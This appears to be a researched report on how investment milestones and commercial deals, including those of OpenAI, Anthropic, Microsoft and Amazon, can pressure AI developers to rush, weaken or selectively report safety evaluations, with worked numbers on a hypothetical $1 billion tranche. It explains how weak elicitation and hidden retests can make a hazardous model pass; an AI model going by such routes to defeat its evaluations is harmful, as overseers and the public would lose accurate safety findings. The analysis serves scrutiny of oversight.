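# Funding and commercial deals tied to safety evaluations: pressure on AI developers and evaluators

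## How a payment tied to a safety test changes what people do

Investors, acquirers and large customers often agree to pay or invest only after a specified event, called a financing milestone. The milestone can be a sales figure, a patent or the arrival of a new chief executive. It can also be a safety sign-off, a decision by a company, an outside evaluator or a regulator that a product is safe enough to proceed. For example, a biotechnology company may get its next funds after a clinical trial, and the former owners of a medical-device maker may get the last part of their price once a regulator clears the device. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test their most capable models for serious dangers, usually before release, and those tests can also serve as milestones.

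Tying a payment to a safety test is meant to keep the payer from funding a dangerous product and give the developer a reason to build a safe one. But it also gives the developer a financial stake in the test result, and the developer usually has a say in how the testing is done. Economists have studied this problem in venture capital for decades, though mostly without considering safety. There is little direct evidence from AI, so the argument has to rely more on theory and arithmetic than is ideal.

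### Why investors pay in stages

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies, many of which fail, so they tend to pay in instalments, called tranches. Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, distinguish two ways of doing this. Under round financing, the parties negotiate each tranche when the company needs money. Under milestone financing, the first contract sets what the company must achieve, and the investor has to pay once it does. In their sample of 464 German financing rounds from 1991 to 2004, investors paid in tranches in 70% of cases. Of these, 59% used round financing alone, 17% used milestone financing alone and 24% used both.

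An investor who negotiates each funding round separately can respond to a worrying safety report by asking for another test or a lower price, or by ending its involvement with the company. Under a milestone contract, the investor must pay if the company passes, so the whole payment can depend on a single test result.

In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) examined the contracts behind 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. In 14.6% of the rounds, investors held back part of the sum they had committed and released it only on stated conditions. The share was 20.4% in first rounds, when investors knew the company least. In two deals, they paid just 5% at signing. Some of the conditions were similar in form to a safety milestone, with money due when a company completed new clinical tests or obtained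 a patent. Approval of a drug by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also appears, but as a trigger for employees' shares rather than the investors' cash. The contracts are old and none concerns AI, but they show that investors can make payments depend on such conditions, and that only a minority of these deals did so.

The main attraction of paying in stages is that the investor can stop. Kaplan and Stromberg describe a conditional tranche as, in effect, a right to liquidate the venture if it goes badly, and one tied more firmly to performance than the prospect of a later funding round. Bienz and Hirsch give further reasons from the theoretical literature. A founder who can lose the next tranche works harder. Accepting staged payments also signals the founder's confidence, since a weak company is more likely to be cut off. And an investor who has put in only a little money is in a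 better position if an indispensable founder threatens to leave unless the terms improve. The drawbacks they list are the delay caused by repeated negotiation, the chance that the investor will later exploit its strong position, and the temptation to doctor the information that determines the next payment.

### Paying for a result, for a finished test, or by a date

Contracts can tie payment to a safety test in different ways. An outcome-contingent payment is due only if the result is favourable, while a completion-contingent payment is due once someone has finished and reported an agreed evaluation, whatever the result. A contract can also add a deadline to either.

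The venture contracts contain all of these. A requirement to obtain a patent depends on an outcome. A requirement to complete clinical tests, at least as Kaplan and Stromberg summarise it, depends only on completion, so a company could in principle meet it with disappointing data. Excluding share vesting, about 55% of the contingencies in their sample had a time limit, typically 12 to 18 months from signing. The required outcome can also be a regulator's decision. In Fora's *Hedging a bet or starving startups of cash?*, Finn Murphy of Frontline Ventures, a Dublin investor that generally avoids tranches, recalled a payments start-up that had to win regulatory approval before it received any more money. He called such cases exceptions, because young companies need flexibility.

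If payment depends on passing a safety test, the developer gains from any change that makes a pass more likely, including a weaker test. That incentive disappears when payment depends only on completing the test, although the developer may still prefer the cheapest test that counts as complete. Deadlines reward speed in both cases.

### The safety tests an AI payment could depend on

An AI safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Most set capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's threshold for models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy a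 model that has reached such a threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Signing off on a model under this policy therefore involves judging whether it has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and both judgements are open to dispute.

They also leave room for a weak test. A language model does not show everything it can do on request. Testers have to draw out its abilities with good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts. This process is called elicitation, and a half-hearted effort can make a capable model look harmless. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks included an intention to elicit full capabilities, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. By July 2026, the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker, according to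 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

Safety frameworks also change, which makes contracts harder to draft. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, four of them after version 3.0 of February 2026. If a contract makes payment depend on "compliance with the developer's safety framework" without naming a version, the developer can change what it must do to be paid by rewriting the framework.

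Outside testing could in principle fix the standard. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its AI models or reviews its safety practices, but it is usually less independent than "outside" suggests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies building the leading models largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Developers also choose who may examine a model and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. A tester who can only send questions and read answers cannot carry out many rigorous audits.

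Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator's finding should apply only to the version and conditions of use that the evaluator examined, and that an updated model needs a new review. Without this rule, a developer could collect a milestone payment based on the evaluation of one version and release another.

### Window dressing

Economists call the manipulation of an interim signal "window dressing". *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003), the standard treatment, models an investor who funds a project in stages and keeps the option to abandon it. Partway through, both sides see some measure of short-term performance. The entrepreneur wants the project to continue and can inflate that measure, which makes the investor less likely to pull out but doesn't improve the project. The investor staged the funding to keep the right to stop, but must now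 decide whether to use it with worse information.

An earlier version of the same work, Cornelli and Yosha's *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), concludes that with an ordinary mixture of debt and shares, the entrepreneur will always manipulate the interim signal. It proposes a convertible security instead, which is a loan or similar claim that the investor may exchange for shares on terms fixed in advance. The investor abandons the project if the signal is poor, but converts if it is very good, taking a substantial fraction of the company at the entrepreneur's expense. Inflating the signal therefore makes abandonment less likely but conversion more likely, and with the right conversion terms it is no longer worthwhile for the entrepreneur.

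The idea is elegant, but it fits real contracts poorly. Convertible preferred stock appears in 204 of the 213 financing rounds that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, but its terms differ from the model's. In the model, the investor must decide whether to convert before the project's true quality is known. The real securities had no expiry date and usually converted only when the company went public or was sold. The model also requires the investor's share of the profits to rise after a good interim result, but in the real contracts it tended to fall.

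Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, objects on other grounds. The founder's effort also affects whether the project turns out well, and a security that takes away shares after good news weakens the reason to make that effort. Laux proposes paying the founder when things stop. In a simplified form, his founder chooses a level of manipulation

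m = (1 − a)(B − Y) / k,

where m is the chance that a bad project nevertheless shows a good signal, a is the chance that the project is good, B is what the founder personally gains from carrying on, Y is the payment on termination, and k measures how costly it is to fake the signal. When Y equals B the founder has nothing to lose from an honest bad result, and manipulation falls to zero.

Laux illustrates the formula with a case in which the investor decides whether to replace the founder, and shows that the decision on a further tranche works in the same way. He sets a at 0.6, B at 2 and k at 1.6. With no termination payment, half of the bad cases would pass. A payment of 2 would stop all of them, but it would leave investors at most 4.32, which is less than the 4.78 the project costs. The largest payment the founder can offer and still raise the money is 1.39, and about 15% of bad cases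 still pass at that level. Manipulation therefore persists even though everybody foresees it, because the founder could not raise the money with a contract that removed it.

Two of Laux's results matter for AI. A larger follow-on investment makes manipulation worse because it uses up money that could have gone into termination payments, just when the decision to continue matters more. Manipulation is also easier where outsiders have trouble judging the measurements, and Laux names AI and biotechnology as examples. These are predictions from a model of commercial quality, and he does not test them on AI companies. They also hold only for founders who are short of money relative to what the project needs, so they would not apply to a developer that could pay for its next model out of its own revenue.

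In *Throwing Good Money After Bad*, Bernhardt, Hollifield and Hughson build a model in which manipulation is costly but a certain amount of it improves the quality of the ventures that continue. Laux acknowledges that his own conclusion, that manipulation is purely wasteful, depends on good projects never producing a bad signal by accident. Safety tests do raise false alarms, so a developer who contests a finding may be right. That is a reason to give developers a way to appeal openly, but it hardly justifies letting them weaken the test out of the payer's sight.

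Safety is a harder case than the theory allows for, because a dangerous AI model may injure people who have no part in the contract. In the theory, the investor wants the truth because it bears the loss if a bad project continues. An investor that expects to bear little of the harm from a dangerous model has less reason to insist on a strict test.

### A $1 billion tranche

Suppose an investor will pay a developer $1 billion if a safety test of a new model produces no serious finding. The model has a 20% chance of containing a serious hazard. A full test detects 80% of such hazards, and a rushed test detects 50%. For simplicity, neither test ever flags a safe model. These numbers are invented, and only the direction of the results is meant to apply to real deals.

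With the full test, the model has an 84% chance of passing: 80% that it is safe, plus 4% that it is hazardous and the test misses the problem (20% of 20%). The rushed test misses half of hazardous models, so the second figure rises to 10% and the chance of passing to 90%. The six extra percentage points come entirely from hazardous models that the full test would have stopped, and they raise the developer's expected payment by $60 million. The chance that a model that has passed is hazardous rises from 4.8% (4 in 84) to 11.1% (10 in 90).

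The developer would also suffer if a hazard came to light after release, through lawsuits, lost customers or worse. Rushing raises the chance of releasing a hazardous model by the same six points, so on these assumptions it pays only if the developer's own loss from a released hazard is below $1 billion, the size of the tranche. With a larger tranche, the developer would have to expect a larger loss of its own before the full test became the better choice. Harm to other people affects this calculation only if a court holds the developer liable or its conscience leads it to count that harm.

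A developer can get much the same benefit without changing the test through selective reporting, which means disclosing favourable results and leaving out unfavourable ones. If a developer runs the full test three times and the errors are independent, a hazardous model passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. Reporting only the best result is therefore almost as good for the developer as the rushed test, even though the investor sees a report of a full test that was carried out honestly.

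The same three tests would be excellent evidence if the investor saw all the results. A hazardous model would have only a 0.8% chance of passing all three, and if any serious finding blocked the payment, about one in 500 models that passed would be hazardous. These calculations assume that the tests' errors are independent. That overstates both how much a developer gains from retesting and how much an investor gains from seeing every result, because repeated tests by the same method tend to share blind spots. A developer could make the errors more independent by changing the evaluator or the prompts between attempts.

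| What the developer does | Chance of passing | Expected payment | Chance that a passed model is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the full test once | 84% | $840 million | 4.8% |
| Takes the rushed test once | 90% | $900 million | 11.1% |
| Takes the full test three times, reports the best result | 89.8% | $898 million | 10.9% |
| Halves the hazard to 10%, takes the full test once | 92% | $920 million | 2.2% |

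The last row is the case for safety milestones, because it shows how an investor who ties money to a strict test is paying for safety work. If the full test is fixed and the developer can change only the model, halving the chance of a hazard raises the chance of passing to 92%. That is worth $80 million to the developer, more than it could have gained by rushing, and it makes everybody safer.

How well this works depends on the strength of the test. If h is the chance of a hazard and c is the share of hazards that the test catches, the chance of passing is 1 − hc. Each percentage point that the developer takes off h raises its expected payment by $8 million under the full test but only $5 million under the rushed one, so a weak test also reduces the reward for making the model safer. Each point off c adds $2 million when h is 20% and $1 million when h is 10%, so the developer with the most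 dangerous model gains the most from weakening the test. Safety work is also slow and expensive, while a shorter test saves money even before the tranche arrives.

A deadline increases the incentive to rush. Suppose the offer expires on a set date, and the full test has a one-in-four chance of running past it, while the rushed test always finishes in time. The developer now has a 63% chance of getting the money with the full test and a 90% chance with the rushed one, so the advantage of rushing grows from $60 million to $270 million. Most of that advantage comes from the deadline, so even an honest developer with a safe model would feel pressure to rush.

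### Who is under pressure

Money can distort an evaluation's quality (how likely it is to find the problems that exist), disclosure (which results reach the payer, the regulator and the public) and timing (whether it starts early enough and runs long enough to change a decision). The developer is the obvious concern because in AI it can influence all three. It grants access, often pays for the evaluation, and can set the tester's deadline or limit what the tester may publish.

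An evaluator normally has no claim on the tranche, but it does have an interest in being hired again. When the company being evaluated pays the evaluator, an arrangement known as issuer-pays, a reputation for strictness can lose the evaluator business. Researchers have measured this effect in credit ratings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on selling those companies other services. It also mentions that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it. An evaluator who holds such shares would have a stake in the $60 million. Conflict-of-interest rules address motive, but a payer may also want to catch weak tests afterwards, for example with a backcheck, an unannounced repeat measurement used to check an auditor's report.

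The payer's incentives are the least obvious, because it can gain financially from either a pass or a failure. An investor that already owns a large stake from earlier tranches may accept a thin report, since a failed test lowers the value of that stake. An acquirer can have the opposite interest. In many takeovers, part of the price is an earn-out, which the buyer pays later if the acquired business reaches set milestones. A buyer that has lost enthusiasm for the product saves money when a milestone is missed. Kaplan and Stromberg noted that investors, too, could interpret conditions opportunistically against a founder, and thought that concern for their reputation probably kept this in check. That concern restrains a firm most when it expects to do many similar deals, and less when the deal is the largest it will ever make.

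## Conditional investments in OpenAI and Anthropic

In four large deals of 2025 and 2026, investors promised about $155 billion to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, but about $105 billion of it depended on later events. The conditions were a corporate restructuring, a stock market listing, commercial or performance targets, and a technical milestone that press reports identified as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The published terms of these deals do not make any payment depend on the result of a safety test.

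AGI has no agreed definition, but OpenAI's charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A test for AGI therefore measures how much a system can do. A dangerous system could pass, and the abilities that let it pass would make it more dangerous. A stock market listing brings disclosure rules and more scrutiny from shareholders, but neither the exchange nor the securities regulator tests models for safety, such as by checking whether they could help someone build a weapon.

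Some of the contract terms are secret and could include a safety condition. The deals are still useful evidence of how milestones work in AI finance, including who decides whether one has been met and what the parties do when it becomes inconvenient.

| Deal | Firm part | Conditional part | Published or reported condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and co-investors in OpenAI, 2025 | $20 billion | Up to $20 billion | Corporate restructuring by 31 December 2025 |
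| Amazon in OpenAI, 2026 | $15 billion | $35 billion | A stock market listing or an undisclosed milestone |
| Amazon in Anthropic, 2026 | $5 billion | Up to $20 billion | Commercial milestones |
| Google in Anthropic, 2026 | $10 billion | $30 billion | Performance targets |

### Microsoft and the AGI clause

The best-known milestone in AI finance predates all of these deals and worked in reverse, because reaching it would have taken rights away from the investor. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it to July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. OpenAI said then that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The licence would exclude anything that counted as AGI, and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had the power to decide when AGI had been reached.

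The charter's definition of AGI is too loose for a contract worth billions. Willison recounts that The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a financial definition in 2023. Under that definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This is easier to argue about in court than "most economically valuable work", but a system's ability to generate profits is still a forecast, and the figure does not measure safety.

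OpenAI had an obvious reason to declare AGI early, because a successful declaration would have let it stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a press report from April 2026. For example, if OpenAI's annual revenue were $30 billion (an invented figure), Microsoft's share would be $6 billion. Microsoft had the opposite interest. Its stake of about 27% in OpenAI softened the conflict slightly, because it would have gained, loosely speaking, 27 cents from each dollar that OpenAI no longer paid out. It would still have lost the other 73 cents, as well as its special access to the technology.

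OpenAI also had reasons not to declare that it had AGI. Doing so would have meant a dispute with its main supplier of computing power, probably in court, and would have invited regulators to ask what the company was doing to control AGI. So the clause may have been more useful to OpenAI as a threat than if invoked.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI would no longer have the final decision (OpenAI, 2025). The new terms also made less of the deal depend on AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Three things still depended on the panel's finding or on AGI itself: the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other companies' software through its Azure cloud, and Microsoft's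 access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

On paper, the panel was an improvement on self-certification because it would have stopped OpenAI from ending the payments by claiming AGI prematurely. But under the announced terms, the panel acted only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it offered no remedy if OpenAI built AGI and did not say so. The companies also did not publish who would choose the experts, who would pay them or what evidence they would see.

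Such a panel would be a poor model for safety testing for a more basic reason. A developer that wants a declaration of AGI will show its system at its best, so the panel would have had to guard against exaggeration, whereas a safety evaluator has to find abilities that the developer has no financial reason to reveal.

Six months later, the companies had removed the trigger entirely or almost entirely. In February 2026 they had said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but on 27 April OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical summaries of an amended agreement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

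Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. They are almost certainly right about the money. But the summaries don't mention AGI, the panel, or Microsoft's access to research methods, so a declaration of AGI might still have some effect on that access.

Neither company gave a reason beyond flexibility and certainty, but the benefit to each is clear. Microsoft had risked losing its payments on a date nobody could predict, while OpenAI had an open-ended obligation that would stop only when a panel agreed with it. Replacing the milestone with a date and a cap let both companies work out what the contract was worth, which matters particularly to a company planning to list its shares.

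The companies may have given up the AGI trigger as part of a bargain that was mainly about cloud computing. TechCrunch reported that the new terms also settled a dispute over Amazon. Microsoft had the right to host every OpenAI product that customers reached through a programming interface. OpenAI's February deal with Amazon conflicted with that right, and Microsoft was considering legal action. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought the change would also help with regulators worried about customers being locked in to Microsoft.

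A threshold for a specific danger, such as OpenAI's for biological and chemical threats, would be easier to write into a contract than AGI, because the question is narrower and testers have methods for it. But the same pressure would apply to any threshold that leaves room for judgement and that billions of dollars depend on. The parties would have good commercial reasons to replace it with something they could measure, and they would have no duty to ask anyone else first.

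### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI looked like an ordinary milestone contract. On 27 February 2026, Amazon said it would invest $15 billion, then another $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". While the parties were still negotiating, The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* had reported what the conditions might be. After the deal closed, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) said the $35 billion depended on a stock market listing or a technological milestone.

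It remains uncertain whether that milestone was AGI. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to rule it out when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But that remark covers deals that end at AGI, like Microsoft's, so it doesn't rule out a payment that falls due at AGI.

Amazon published the agreement, with passages blacked out, as an attachment to its *Form 8-K* (2026), the form American companies use to report major events. Unlike the press accounts, the agreement shows that Amazon could buy any or all of the remaining shares whenever it chose before a listing. The conditions governed when Amazon had to buy them. If OpenAI notified it of a "Mandatory Funding Event", Amazon would have five business days to buy the rest. A notice that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares would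 also force the purchase, on a slightly longer timetable. If neither event occurred, the obligation would lapse at the end of 2028. The companies withheld the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event.

Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which cites Amazon's regulatory filing of 31 July. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying early. An AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), says that OpenAI had met neither milestone and that, according to people familiar with the matter, Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated their contract.

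The way Amazon paid supports this account. Either a Mandatory Funding Event or a listing would have required it to buy all the remaining shares at once. Amazon instead bought about two-fifths of them in one quarter and the rest in the next, which fits its right to buy "all or any portion" at its own discretion. This isn't conclusive, because the agreement also allowed a partial purchase where the law permitted Amazon to buy only some of the shares. But on the available evidence, Amazon probably used an option it had held from the first day rather than waiving the milestone.

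Amazon may well have waived a different condition. Its obligation to buy was also subject to others, including regulatory approval, the absence of a takeover agreement, and two conditions headed "Specified Event(s)" and "Commercial Agreements", whose contents are secret. Amazon could waive any of them. The published text doesn't show whether the dispute with Microsoft was one of the specified events, though that would fit with reports that Amazon paid after the dispute ended.

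Amazon's motive for paying before a listing was more likely the cloud business that came with the shares than their price, which the agreement had fixed at about $688 each. *Amazon deal with OpenAI shakes up AI landscape* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to spending $138 billion on Amazon's chips and hardware over eight years, and a customer with more cash is better able to keep such a commitment. GeekWire notes that the investment and the cloud business were also legally linked, since the $35 billion commitment would end if the companies terminated their collaboration agreement.

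The milestone thus protected OpenAI in case Amazon changed its mind, but it never stopped Amazon from paying. If the redacted definition had required passing an independent safety test, Amazon would have had to pay after a pass, but it could still have paid after a fail or before the test was run. To prevent funding for a dangerous model, a contract would have to forbid payment before the condition is met, and someone would have to be able to enforce that ban. OpenAI and Amazon could change any term of their agreement by written consent, and the agreement expressly bars anyone else from enforcing it.

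This flexibility has advantages. A developer that fails a safety test may need money to fix the problem, and an investor who is free to pay can fund the repair. If both sides expect the investor to ignore a missed milestone, the developer also has less reason to make the model look safer than it is. But the developer has just as little reason to make the model safer, so a soft safety milestone would do less harm than a strict one only because it would have less effect of any kind.

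Under the published terms, OpenAI had to send notice of a Mandatory Funding Event within two business days, and its chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify at each purchase that certain other conditions held. The secret definition of the event may name an outside judge. If it does not, OpenAI, which stood to receive up to $35 billion, would itself have reported that the milestone had been met, and Amazon would have had a week to object. That may be tolerable for a listing, which anyone can observe, but it would be a poor way to verify a claim about what a model can do or how safe it is.

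A payment for reaching AGI, if that was the milestone, would also have affected safety work indirectly, by rewarding OpenAI for making its models more capable but not for understanding or controlling them. OpenAI already had strong reasons to improve their abilities, so the effect might have been small. No evidence has emerged that the prospect of this money changed any evaluation.

### Performance targets at Anthropic

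Two months after the OpenAI deal, Amazon and Google made similarly structured investments in Anthropic, four days apart. Amazon would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more "tied to certain commercial milestones", as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Anthropic Expand Strategic Collaboration* (2026) reports, while Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. Google committed $10 billion in cash, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

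Amazon's phrase suggests sales, or Anthropic's use of Amazon's services. "Performance targets" is vaguer and could refer to the business or to the models. Neither phrase naturally describes a safety evaluation, and a company that had made $30 billion conditional on such a test would have had strong reason to publicize it.

Commercial milestones can still put pressure on safety tests, because a model earns nothing while its release waits for an evaluator to finish. If a tranche depends on reaching a revenue target by a set date, each week of extra testing before a major release makes the target harder to reach, much as if the contract had set a deadline for the test itself. Whether the Anthropic deals work this way depends on undisclosed details, especially whether the targets have dates and how close Anthropic was to meeting them.

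Anthropic was also in a good position to resist such pressure. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that both investors bought at a valuation of $350 billion, while others had been offering to invest at more than $800 billion. Bloomberg takes this as a sign that Amazon got better terms than other recent investors. Amazon's price was lower than in the later offers, but it was the same as in Anthropic's February round, because the $380 billion valuation usually quoted for that round includes the $30 billion raised. With offers at twice the price, Anthropic could miss a milestone and raise the money elsewhere. An investor who wanted to impose a demanding safety condition would have had little leverage for the same reason.

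Amazon also has a financial reason not to be strict. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's quarterly report, which valued its Anthropic holdings at the end of March 2026 at $32.0 billion in non-voting preferred stock and $42.2 billion in convertible notes. The total is about $74 billion, so a safety finding that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would have cost Amazon over $7 billion on paper. Amazon has good reason to want a serious hazard found before release, because a disaster would cost it even more, but it has much less reason to want the finding published.

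Amazon has few other ways to influence Anthropic's safety decisions. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that it has no representative on the company's board or on the trust that appoints some of the directors, and its preferred stock carries no votes. Amazon bought another $10 billion of this stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, twice the sum due immediately under the April deal. The other $5 billion may have been due because Anthropic met a milestone, or it may have been a separate purchase.

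Newsquawk notes that non-voting shares have historically kept investments like this outside formal merger review. Competition law may therefore discourage a large investor from seeking a say over safety tests, because a right to block a release would look more like control than a sales target does. Nobody involved has given this as the reason for the terms, but it is an obstacle to large technology companies policing safety through their investments.

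### SoftBank's deadline and the attorneys general

On 31 March 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion of that planned to come from other investors. This deal did more for safety than any other, although it had no safety condition. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and investors' returns were capped. Investors wanted it to become a more conventional company with ordinary shares.

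OpenAI could not safely do this on its own authority. State attorneys general supervise charities, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, both had a claim to review the plan. Either could have gone to court. SoftBank's milestone was a corporate event, but OpenAI could reach it in time only if neither official objected.

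OpenAI had planned for the nonprofit to give up control but dropped the idea in May 2025 after discussions with the two attorneys general's offices. In September the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbot use and said that its safety practices were part of their review. On 28 October, Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

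Under the terms, directors of the new company, a public benefit corporation, may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues, not the financial interests of shareholders. Directors of an ordinary company have to give those interests great weight, and even directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance them against its public purpose. In the earlier example of a $1 billion tranche, a director bound by this rule could not count the tranche as a reason to accept a rushed test.

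The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand more safeguards and halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board. He is not on the company's board but may attend its meetings as an observer. OpenAI must also give the officials advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

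These powers have limits. The rule binds directors, but employees plan and run most tests, and many of them own shares. Directors will also often have to judge whether a question is about safety. A debate over delaying a launch by two weeks to finish an evaluation can easily be described as one about product schedules. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The terms required only that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's.

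SoftBank's deadline could have helped or hurt the officials, but the usual concern is that a deadline pushes the reviewer to approve. If talks had dragged on into December, critics could have said that Jennings and Bonta were about to cost an American company up to $20 billion in the middle of a technological race. An official who wants several things from a company may also settle for less on one of them. California had an economic interest in keeping OpenAI, and when Bonta announced the agreement, he listed the company's promise to stay in the state among his achievements.

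But OpenAI would have borne nearly all the cost of delay. The attorneys general had no money at stake and could have continued their review in January. Each week made it riskier for OpenAI to contest a demand, so on balance the deadline probably strengthened the officials' bargaining position. They also finished two months early, which suggests they had enough time. This evidence is circumstantial, though. OpenAI made its largest concession, on nonprofit control, nearly eight months before the deadline, and the officials' legal powers might have been enough to secure it without the deadline.

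OpenAI also wanted Microsoft, its largest outside shareholder, to support the restructuring, and the two companies announced their new agreement on the day the attorneys general gave their consent. Microsoft received a stake worth about $135 billion, longer rights to OpenAI's technology and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. The funding deadline seems to have strengthened the position of anyone whose consent OpenAI needed and who could wait. Microsoft used that position mainly to obtain commercial terms, while the attorneys general, whose job was to protect a charitable purpose, asked for safety terms.

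An evaluator that the developer pays and can replace would not have that advantage, because the developer could respond to the deadline by finding a quicker evaluator. OpenAI could not choose another attorney general without moving its legal home and headquarters, and even that might not have removed its charitable assets from the two officials' authority.

But this leverage ended in December 2025, when SoftBank completed its investment and the officials could no longer hold up a payment by withholding their consent. If OpenAI's directors let commercial interests influence a safety decision after that, Jennings and Bonta would have to find out about it and then enforce the terms.

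## The time, access and money given to people who test AI models

A developer can gain from a shorter safety test even when no investor has set a milestone. Testing delays the revenue from a new model, a rival may launch first, and a company that plans to sell shares wants to show buyers rising sales. In 2026, OpenAI's revenue passed an annual rate of $40 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. If a new model added 5% to that (an invented figure), two extra weeks of testing would cost about $77 million in revenue. That is more than the $60 million the developer in the earlier example expected to gain by rushing, and the cost would be higher if customers switched to a competitor while they waited.

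### Hurried tests at OpenAI

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o, launched that May, into one week. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and one told the paper that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

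The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to do work that had once taken months. One person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, while some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources, and neither identified a hazard that OpenAI missed because it hurried. Automation can also shorten a test without weakening it, since testers can run a model through thousands of standard questions overnight. But automation helps less with elicitation, where testers have to work out why a model failed before they try again, so OpenAI's reply answers only part of the complaint.

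Safety and commercial staff at the company were in conflict in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then a senior executive, often had to settle arguments between them, and that around half of the safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who moved to Anthropic, said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". People leave jobs for many reasons, though, so these departures are poor evidence about the quality of any particular test.

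Another complaint in 2025 was that outsiders often tested an early version of a model instead of the one the public would use. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. Testers benefit from having both because developers have time to fix problems found in an early version, and testers can then check the fixes in a late one.

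### What outside testers received in 2026

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it gave METR ten business days of access to the model, including the reasoning it writes out before answering (METR, 2026). METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own to complement this. Such an evaluation can catch a weak argument or an implausible claim, but it would be less likely to catch a developer that left something out of its answers.

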